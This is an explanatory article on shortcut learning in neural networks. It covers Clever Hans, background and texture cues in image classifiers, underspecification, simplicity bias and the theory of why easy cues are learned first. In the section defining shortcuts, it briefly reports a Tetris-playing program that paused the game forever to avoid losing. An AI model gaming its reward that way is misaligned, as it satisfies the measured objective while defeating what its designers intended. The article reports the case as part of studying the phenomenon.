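# Shortcut learning: when trained networks rely on cues their designers thought irrelevant

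## What it means for a network to use a cue

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained system to solve its task using a feature that accompanied the right answer during training, instead of the feature its designers had in mind. The system does well when the two features occur together and fails when they don't. The best-known case involves a horse, but most research concerns artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values.

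Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent about four years teaching his horse Hans to count, read and calculate, rewarding him with bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. By September 1904 his answers were good enough that thirteen men, including a circus manager, met to look for tricks and found none. That autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the tests that explained the performance, varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see (*Clever Hans*, 1907).

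Pfungst varied what the questioner knew by showing Hans number cards that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 when the questioner knew the card. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated them knowing the answers. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders to vary what he could see. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. An earlier pair of blinders had been too small for anyone to be sure what Hans saw, and in those doubtful trials he was right 72% of the time. Pfungst suspected that such trials led a Berlin newspaper to report that Hans managed perfectly well in blinders.

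The signal was tiny. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results. In a crossed test like this one, the feature the trainer intended and the feature under suspicion point to different answers, so the response shows which one the learner follows.

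Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, repeat a similar story about laboratory rats. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. They were in fact smelling the paint on the walls, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story comes from a conversation with Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, so it is weaker evidence than Pfungst's trial counts.

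### Why held-out data miss the problem

A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". A policy is a rule, here a trained network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A classifier is one kind of policy, whose only action is to output a label.

Classifiers usually learn from a training set, a collection of inputs paired with correct answers. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the network's internal values to reduce its errors on that set. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward instead of correct answers to copy, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Hans was trained in roughly the same way, with carrots as the reward.

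A network can score well on its training set by memorising it. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training and measure accuracy on these held-out test data. This detects memorisation but not a rule like Hans's, because developers normally pool all their data and split it at random. Any accidental regularity in the collection then appears in both parts in about the same proportion.

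*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the NIST collection of handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular version, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, but this also discarded the evidence about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

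The same paper has a thought experiment about cows and camels, described here with example numbers added. Suppose a collection holds 100 photographs of each animal, with most of the cows on grass and most of the camels on sand. A network has learned only the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel". Someone then edits every photograph to swap grass and sand.

| Photographs | On grass | On sand | Right under "grass means cow" |
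|---|---|---|---|
| Cows, as collected | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| Camels, as collected | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| Cows, backgrounds swapped | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Camels, backgrounds swapped | 95 | 5 | 5 |

On the photographs as collected, the rule gets 190 of 200 right, or 95%. It would score about 95% on held-out photographs from the same source. On the swapped photographs, it gets 10 of 200 right, or 5%. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing because the rule still uses the wrong feature, exactly as before.

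A network that goes by the animal's shape and misclassifies one photograph in twenty, whatever the background, also scores 95% on held-out data, but it keeps that score after the swap. The average score on the original photographs is the same for both networks. Breaking the scores down by animal and background reveals the difference in this case, because ten of the 200 original photographs show an animal on the unusual background. The grass rule gets all ten wrong, while the shape rule should get nine or ten right. If every cow had stood on grass and every camel on sand, no breakdown of the original data would have revealed the difference.

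Arjovsky and colleagues suggest keeping data from different sources separate. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that grass is an unstable cue for recognizing cows.

### Cues, shortcuts and spurious correlations

A cue is any feature of the input that carries information about the right answer in the training data. In the cow photographs, the grass and the shape of the animal are both cues. The intended cue is the one the designer wants the network to use, which here is the shape. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses an unintended cue, does well on data like the training data, and fails on data where that cue no longer predicts the right answer.

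The word "shortcut" came into general use mainly through a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. Researchers had for years described such failures under separate headings, including dataset bias, learning under covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were symptoms of one problem, and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder tests, such as real-world use.

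Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by narrowing down the set of possible rules, using a toy task of telling stars from moons. Most rules a network might implement do not fit the training images. For example, "a white pixel means star" fails because both shapes contain white pixels. Other rules fit the training images but fail on held-out ones, which is overfitting. The rules that pass both tests include both shortcuts and what the designer intended, and only data that differ systematically from the training set can separate them.

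In their images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore classify the images by shape, number of white pixels or location. The small network they trained learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the label. They add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image. The cue a network learns therefore depends on the training process as well as the data.

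They also count as shortcuts some cases from reinforcement learning that look rather different. One program learning to play Tetris paused the game so that it would never lose. The fault lay in the reward, which the program could satisfy by pausing, and not in any misleading feature of the screen.

The definition does not settle what the designer intended or which testing conditions count. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging. The related term "spurious correlation" has the same difficulty. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arose by chance or because a third factor produced both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 4% used the word in a causal sense. The most common reason for calling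 a correlation spurious, given in 44% of the papers, was that it would not hold on new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it was harmful (28%) or that a human would not use it (18%), and a paper could give more than one reason.

Bell and Wang also point out that researchers rarely name the new data they have in mind. This matters because no rule works on every conceivable dataset, so if correlations had to hold "in general", all of them would be spurious.

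A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but is not expected to hold everywhere the network is used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by the way someone collected the data. Waterbirds, for example, really do appear over water more often than landbirds do. If only the photographs of waterbirds happened to carry a photographer's signature, that link would exist only in the collection. Both kinds of correlation can lead to shortcuts, and even a perfect correlation can be spurious. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water in the background would be the intended cue.

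A shortcut is usually revealed by a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a network was trained on and those it is used in later. The swapped photographs are an extreme example. A mild shift, say to 90% of cows on grass and 90% of camels on sand, would lower the grass rule's score only to 90%, and a developer might well attribute the drop to harder pictures.

### Present, readable and used

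The observation set is the list of variables that a designer says a network receives and may base its decision on. Von Osten's list for Hans would have included the spoken question and the card or balls to be counted, but not the angle of the questioner's head. Engineers make such lists for artificial agents too. In causal influence diagrams, a kind of graph for analysing decisions, an arrow runs from each listed variable to the decision. The list describes what the agent can use, and a different kind of evidence is needed to show what it does use.

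A network responds to a variable if changing that variable, while holding fixed everything it doesn't cause, would change the network's decision in at least one case. In symbols, f responds to V if f(s′) ≠ f(s) for at least one situation s, where f(s) is the decision in s, and s′ is s with V and its effects changed. How often the decision changes is a separate measurement. In the edited cow photographs, the grass rule's decision changes every time the background changes and never when only the animal does.

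Hans shows why the words "not caused by it" matter. If someone changes the card while the questioner can see it, the questioner's head will jerk at a different tap, and Hans will stop at a different number. By the definition, Hans did respond to the card, through the questioner. When the questioner could not see the card, the questioner's movements no longer depended on it, and Hans lost nearly all his accuracy. To find out whether Hans could read, one has to hold the questioner's movements fixed.

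A network uses a cue when the cue changes its decision. This is easy to confuse with the cue being present in the input, or with a researcher being able to read it off the network's internal activity, but both can be true of a cue the network doesn't use.

Researchers usually look for information in a network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activity at one layer, W and b are fitted on examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. High accuracy means that the property can be predicted from the activity at that layer. However, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, this information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later parts of the network.

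There is evidence that this happens. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on models that encode linguistic properties their training task did not require, and other work in which a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much the information affected the model's behaviour. A more direct test of whether a model uses information is to remove or change it and see whether the output changes.

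For robot policies, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) sets out a three-step scale. A signal is weakly decodable if a probe finds it in data like the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after someone alters the inputs the signal depends on. It is steerable if the policy uses it to make decisions. Strong decodability does not establish that the policy uses the signal this way.

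Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show the difference between information that can be decoded from an image network and information the network uses. They trained a network to count black squares and rectangles, up to ten of them, until it made no errors on training or test images. The network cuts an image into patches and carries a set of numbers, called a token, for each patch through twelve layers. Huang and Chang ran it on an image with two objects, then on the same image with one object removed. They then copied the remaining object's token from the first run into the second.

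Copying the token in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the token changed nothing. Huang and Chang found the same pattern across 20 pairs of images. Because they tested one small network on artificial pictures, the result is little guide to how common this mismatch is elsewhere. It does show that a probe's success doesn't prove the network uses the information, nor does a probe's failure prove the network ignores it.

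## How training selects among cues that predict the label

If every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, classifying the images by background gives the same answers as classifying them by the animal's shape. Training returns only one network, so something other than the data must determine which rule the network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks that do equally well on held-out data.

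The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well, but each person initially infects three others under the first pair and only 1.4 under the second. When they fitted the model to simulated early infections, the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of D.

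They then looked for the same effect in image classifiers by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. They changed only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. They also made 30 adaptations to ImageNet of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

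| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The evidence for underspecification is the variation between copies of the network, since the drop in accuracy could have other explanations. Copies with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images differed far more on pixelated ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the corrupted images.

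The random seed can also affect how much a network relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences were. For each occupation on a list, they had each version compare a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, while scores on the ordinary similarity test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

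### Predictivity and availability

Some preferences recur across networks, such as the preference for texture over shape in image classifiers, so chance can't fully explain which cues a network learns. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain these preferences by a cue's predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a given network can extract the cue from the input and learn it.

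Hermann and colleagues built artificial data to vary how reliably a cue predicts the label separately from how easily a network can extract it. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_c for the intended ("core") cue and z_s for the shortcut. The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability, which is that cue's predictivity. The network receives only 100 input values, x = α_c w_c z_c + α_s w_s z_s, where w_c and w_s are random directions and the factors α set how strongly each cue appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent without making it more reliable. The researchers could also make a cue harder to extract by first passing it through several layers of a random network.

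Some use of the shortcut can be sensible, since two imperfect cues together may predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers, and counted only reliance beyond that classifier's as bias. The intended cue was right 90% of the time throughout. When the shortcut was equally reliable but more prominent, networks relied on it more. When it was prominent enough, they favoured it even though it was less reliable. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks, which only compute weighted sums of their inputs, had relatively little.

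The same paper proves that in very wide two-layer networks with linear units, prominence doesn't affect which cue the network is more sensitive to. With ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product αμ, where α is the cue's prominence and μ rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as prominent. In the experiments on depth, Hermann and colleagues made the shortcut 64 times as prominent. The proof uses an approximate formula for ReLU networks, and it shows the direction of the bias more clearly than its size.

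They also trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Using this result alone as evidence of availability would be circular, because it infers that the background is easy to use from the fact that networks use it. Editing the images gives better evidence. Making the bird larger, deleting patches of background or turning the background grey all made networks rely more on the bird, even though the background matched the label as often as before.

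### Several cues that are equally good

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, removed differences in predictivity by using training images in which every cue under study predicts the label perfectly. For example, if each label has its own object size, shape and colour, a network can reach 100% accuracy on these images by using any one of the three. They named the set-up after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes.

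The crossed test uses combinations that never occur in training. For a small blue triangle, the size goes with label 1, the shape with label 2 and the colour with label 3, so the network's answer shows which cue it used. Scimeca and colleagues scored each network on all the combinations, once for each cue, counting the label that goes with that cue as correct. With three labels, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

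The experiments used images of simple figures that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, and photographs of faces labelled for age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers trained a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer ten times each, from different starting values.

On the coloured shapes, all three kinds of network scored close to 100% for colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored 33.3% for the other cues, while the ResNet also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the set of cues, networks used size instead. On the faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue was as dominant as colour had been. None of these three cues could account for the networks' perfect scores on ordinary test images, so the networks had probably found another cue that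 nobody had labelled.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how much of the space of possible parameter settings solves the training task with each cue. They started from a network that used a known cue, moved its parameters a certain distance in a random direction, and trained it again. Networks that began with colour still used colour after large moves, while networks that began with another cue drifted towards colour as the moves got larger. In a second test, the researchers joined a colour solution to an orientation solution by a path along which the training error stayed near zero. Networks along most of the path used colour, and the switch to orientation came close to the orientation end.

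Scimeca and colleagues argue that colour takes up so much of the space of possible network settings because it is simple. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this in general, so they instead counted the internal values in the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the training images by each cue with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the most they tried. Earlier theoretical work suggests that a random setting of a network's values produces a function f with a probability of at most roughly 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b are constants. Simple functions can therefore be vastly more common than complex ones, which makes training more likely to end up at one. This tendency to learn simple functions is called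 simplicity bias, and researchers first used it to explain why networks do so well on new data of the same kind as their training data.

The explanation fits the results but has gaps. Training follows gradients and doesn't draw settings at random. The random-move test also put shape ahead of size, the reverse of the order in which the ResNet used them. The complexity figures measure how simple a cue is for a ResNet and may not apply to other network designs. Location, for instance, was an easy cue for the small network of Geirhos and colleagues but is harder for a convolutional network to use.

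### Why the easy cue comes first

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains why gradients favour simple cues, using a one-layer network with two equally informative cues. The simple cue is positive for one class and negative for the other, so every example pushes its weight in the same direction and the pushes add up. The other cue takes a middle value for one class and either extreme for the other, so different examples push its weight in different directions and the pushes largely cancel.

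In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study learning speed using the neural tangent kernel. For any two examples, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. These numbers determine the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the examples that the network learns independently of one another. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. After training time t, a fraction e^(−ηλt) of the pattern's initial error remains, where η is the learning rate. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, it will have lost 99% of its error by the time the other has lost 37%.

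This calculation assumes that the kernel stays the same during training, which holds for an infinitely wide network. Lim and colleagues also assume that the network is linear and that the inputs form clusters with some spread around their centres. Examples that contain the shortcut form the large clusters, and the exceptions form the small ones. Under these assumptions, the patterns of the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

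Lim and colleagues show that the other patterns never fully catch up if the examples within a cluster vary. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster's final weight in the output is π/(σ² + π), where π is its share of the data and σ² is the spread within clusters. With a spread of 1, a cluster with 45% of the data has a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% has a weight of 0.05, a ratio of more than six. With a spread of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, a ratio of about 1.2.

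This does not contradict the proof by Hermann and colleagues that linear networks have no availability bias, because that proof assumes very little spread and varies how prominent a cue is, not how many examples contain it.

Lim and colleagues also tested a rival explanation. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, and earlier researchers had attributed shortcuts to this pressure toward confidence. One remedy is to penalize large outputs. Lim and colleagues proved that for linear networks, even an extremely strong penalty only leads to the solution that a squared-error loss would have given, which still relies on the shortcut.

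In a check on realistic images from Waterbirds and photographs of celebrities, the kernel of a ResNet-18 aligned better with the shortcut labels than with the true ones. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the shortcut labels were chosen by looking at which labels the network's test predictions matched.

### How one cue suppresses another

After learning one cue, a network may still learn a second, unless the first interferes. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that such interference can occur. Each example in its model is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these values predicts the label on its own. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share λ of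 examples. The remaining values are noise.

The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units. It learns by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each based on a fresh batch of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log(d) as d grows, along with conditions on the batch size, learning rate, width and starting values. Under these assumptions, if the network trains for as long as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on the exceptions as d grows.

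At first, both cues grow exponentially inside the network. The shortcut starts out larger by a factor of about √d, because the third value is informative by itself and the first two are not. The shortcut suppresses the learning of XOR later, through the weight each example has in training. This weight is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is the margin, a measure of how confidently right the network is. An example with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, and one with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.007. Once the shortcut has made the network confident about most examples, they have almost no further influence, even though they are as useful for learning XOR as the exceptions are. Each exception still has a large weight, but there are too few exceptions to make up for the rest.

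The outcome may differ if exceptions remain a fixed share λ of the data. The shortcut stops growing when the margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 2.2 if one example in ten is an exception. In a simplified version with a single neuron, XOR then grows exponentially until it overtakes the shortcut. Its growth rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, and approaches zero as the exceptions disappear. In simulations with 100 input values, networks did learn XOR when exceptions were common enough, but only some neurons carried it, while others still carried the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, and they have no full proof for a fixed share.

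When a shortcut predicts the label in every training example, no example counts against it, and the pressure to learn other cues fades as the network becomes more confident. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies helped. The 2026 paper reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicle, by treating the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as its most important features. Solutions that use the harder cue therefore exist, although ordinary training did not reach them.

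### When networks don't use the simplest cue

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cue a network uses depends on the amount of training data as well as the cue's simplicity. The paper treats learning as compression, where the goal is to send the labels of N examples in the shortest possible message. The message contains a rule, followed by corrections for what the rule gets wrong. Its total length is L + N × E, where L is the length of the rule and E is the average length of the corrections per example. A longer rule that reduces E shortens the message only if there are enough examples for the shorter corrections to outweigh the rule's extra length.

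The test images are handwritten digits, and the task is to say whether each digit is below or above 5. The intended cue is the digit's shape, while its colour is a simple but unreliable cue. A watermark at the edge of the image predicts the label very well in the training data, but using it requires memorising many arbitrary patterns, and it may fail on data from elsewhere. The figures below are invented to show how the formula works, and bold marks the shortest total in each row.

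| Examples (N) | Colour: 100 + 0.3N | Shape: 1,000 + 0.1N | Watermark: 10,000 + 0.02N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,100 | 10,020 |
| 50,000 | 15,100 | **6,000** | 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 101,000 | **30,000** |

Marty and colleagues found that real networks switched cues as the theory predicts. More data moved them from the simple shortcut to the intended cue in one version of the task, and from the intended cue to the complicated watermark in the other. Simplicity bias therefore protects against some shortcuts and encourages others. The formula also explains why networks keep relying on a shortcut that is perfectly correlated with the label. If colour predicts the training labels as well as shape does, E is the same for both, and colour stays ahead no matter how many examples of the same kind one adds.

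Other results count against a fixed order. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* reports that networks learned either from a few low-frequency components of an image, which describe broad changes in brightness, or from many high-frequency ones, which describe fine detail. The 100 versions of BERT differed widely in their use of gender, although they shared a design and training data. The seed made little difference to the order of cues in the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, probably because colour was much easier than the alternatives and chance matters more when cues are closer in difficulty.

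### From small models to large ones

The theorems cover networks much simpler than those in use. The kernel result on learning speed assumes an infinitely wide network, whose kernel stays fixed during training, whereas a real network's kernel changes. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that extending their proof to even three layers would be hard. Their model also has one intended cue and one shortcut, whereas a photograph or a sentence contains many cues. The mechanism, in which a cue learned early reduces the error signal from which the network could learn another, carries over best to real networks.

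BiT, a larger network trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every altered set of images, but its copies still disagreed much more about altered images than about ordinary ones. Hermann and colleagues found that earlier training on ImageNet made networks less dependent on the background in Waterbirds, though changes to the background still affected them. Earlier training can thus make the intended cue more available before training on the new task begins. The BERT models had 340 million parameters, which is small by the standards of current language models, so these experiments don't show which cues a current model will use.

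## Backgrounds, textures and watermarks in image classifiers

### Animals in unfamiliar places

The example of cows on grass comes from a few photographs that Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave to a commercial image-labelling service in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

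A few pictures are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues built a larger test from 57,868 camera-trap images taken at 20 sites in the American Southwest. Camera traps are fixed cameras that fire when they sense heat or motion, so the background at each site hardly changes and no photographer chooses the scene. The researchers trained a network on images from ten of the sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. Because all the sites were in one region, the same kinds of animals appeared in both tests.

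| Input | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The second row complicates the usual reading of this experiment, because the error still more than doubles at new sites after cropping removes most of the background. The background left in the crop could contribute, but so could lighting, camera type and camera angle, which also differ between sites. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The experiment therefore shows clearly that the network failed at new sites, but less clearly which cue was responsible.

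It changed how researchers test wildlife classifiers. According to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), the yearly contests from 2018 to 2021 all used test images from cameras that were not in the training data. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the images from the Southwest, along with others from the Serengeti, to test how well classifiers trained on one continent work on another.

### Taking pictures apart

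*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separated objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet photographs. The researchers sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, and made several altered versions. In one version they removed the object and filled the hole with copies of a strip of the surrounding scene. In others they pasted the object onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a randomly chosen class.

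Pasting leaves artificial edges that could confuse a network whatever the background shows. Both pasted versions have these edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. The table gives the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on pictures from the nine classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
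|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background of its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Difference between the last two | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks do equally well on ordinary pictures, but the second loses more than twice as much accuracy when the background doesn't match the object. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

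Networks trained on pictures with no object in them classified ordinary photographs correctly about 40 to 50% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. A network trained in the normal way classified about 35% of the test pictures correctly in their original form but incorrectly once the object was placed on a random background.

The paper's most quoted figure is that 87.5% of objects could be misclassified because of their background. This is a worst-case figure, which counts every object for which a search found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. A randomly chosen background causes far fewer misclassifications, as the table shows.

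Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet did better on backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. A network can therefore get better at reading backgrounds while depending on them less. Training on objects with random backgrounds cut accuracy on backgrounds alone to 15% and raised accuracy on pictures with randomly mixed backgrounds by 17.3 points, but somewhat lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

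A newer experiment varies how badly the background fits the object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 scenes from which they had erased the original object. They measured the distance between the pasted object's class and the erased object's class using the final layer of a classifier, which holds a vector of weights u for each class. The distance between classes i and j is 1 − cos(u_i, u_j), which is small when the two vectors point in similar directions. They averaged this distance over ten networks, after putting the networks on a common scale.

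All 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant pairings. The models included CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions. The researchers also tested six of the models on the empty scenes. Choosing from 1,000 classes, these models named the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average.

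The measure of distance comes from classifiers, so the result could be circular. The decline also appeared when Bersch and colleagues derived distances from independently trained networks, which partly eases this concern. It took a different form when they used distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings, so the result concerns visual similarity and doesn't extend to every way of defining an odd pairing. Natural scenes mostly interfered with recognition, but in some scenes with human surroundings accuracy rose with distance.

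Bersch and colleagues examined how each image patch contributed to a vision transformer's decisions. In some errors, many patches still contained evidence for the right object, but the final decision did not reflect it. A procedure that gave these patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they analysed. So in some failures blamed on the background, information about the object was present but the network didn't use it.

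### Waterbirds and the worst group

Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the most widely used dataset for testing remedies for shortcut learning, according to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022). In the usual version, 95% of training pictures show a landbird against a land background or a waterbird against a water background.

The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, and researchers report accuracy on the group where the network does worst. A network that relied only on the background would score 0% on this measure. The measure reveals the failure only because someone has already identified the shortcut and labelled the background of every picture. Waterbirds also contains only one planned shortcut, which matters when judging remedies.

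### A cat with an elephant's skin

A network that ignores the background can still classify an object by its texture rather than its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, a method that redraws one picture with the surface pattern of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50's top answer for that image was "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence.

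The full experiment had 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues used only objects and textures that all four networks in the test had classified correctly, so that a wrong answer on the combined picture could not come from a failure to recognize the original object or texture. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then clicked on a category. In the instructions, the researchers said there was no right answer and did not mention shape or texture.

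Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people. Among the networks, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

One reason classifiers rely on texture is that they can label most ImageNet pictures without using shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to contain the outline of an animal. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. When they trained and tested the patch network on these pictures, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%.

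An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The network's design was unchanged, so the training data must account for much of the preference for texture. The new network also performed better on almost every kind of image distortion tested, except blurring.

Later models have moved towards human behaviour, though not steadily. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues reported the closest match to people up to that time. However, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compared two CLIP-type models and found that the one with 8 billion parameters was more accurate but had a markedly lower shape bias than the one with 5 billion. CLIP models built on a ResNet also had a much lower shape bias than those built on a transformer.

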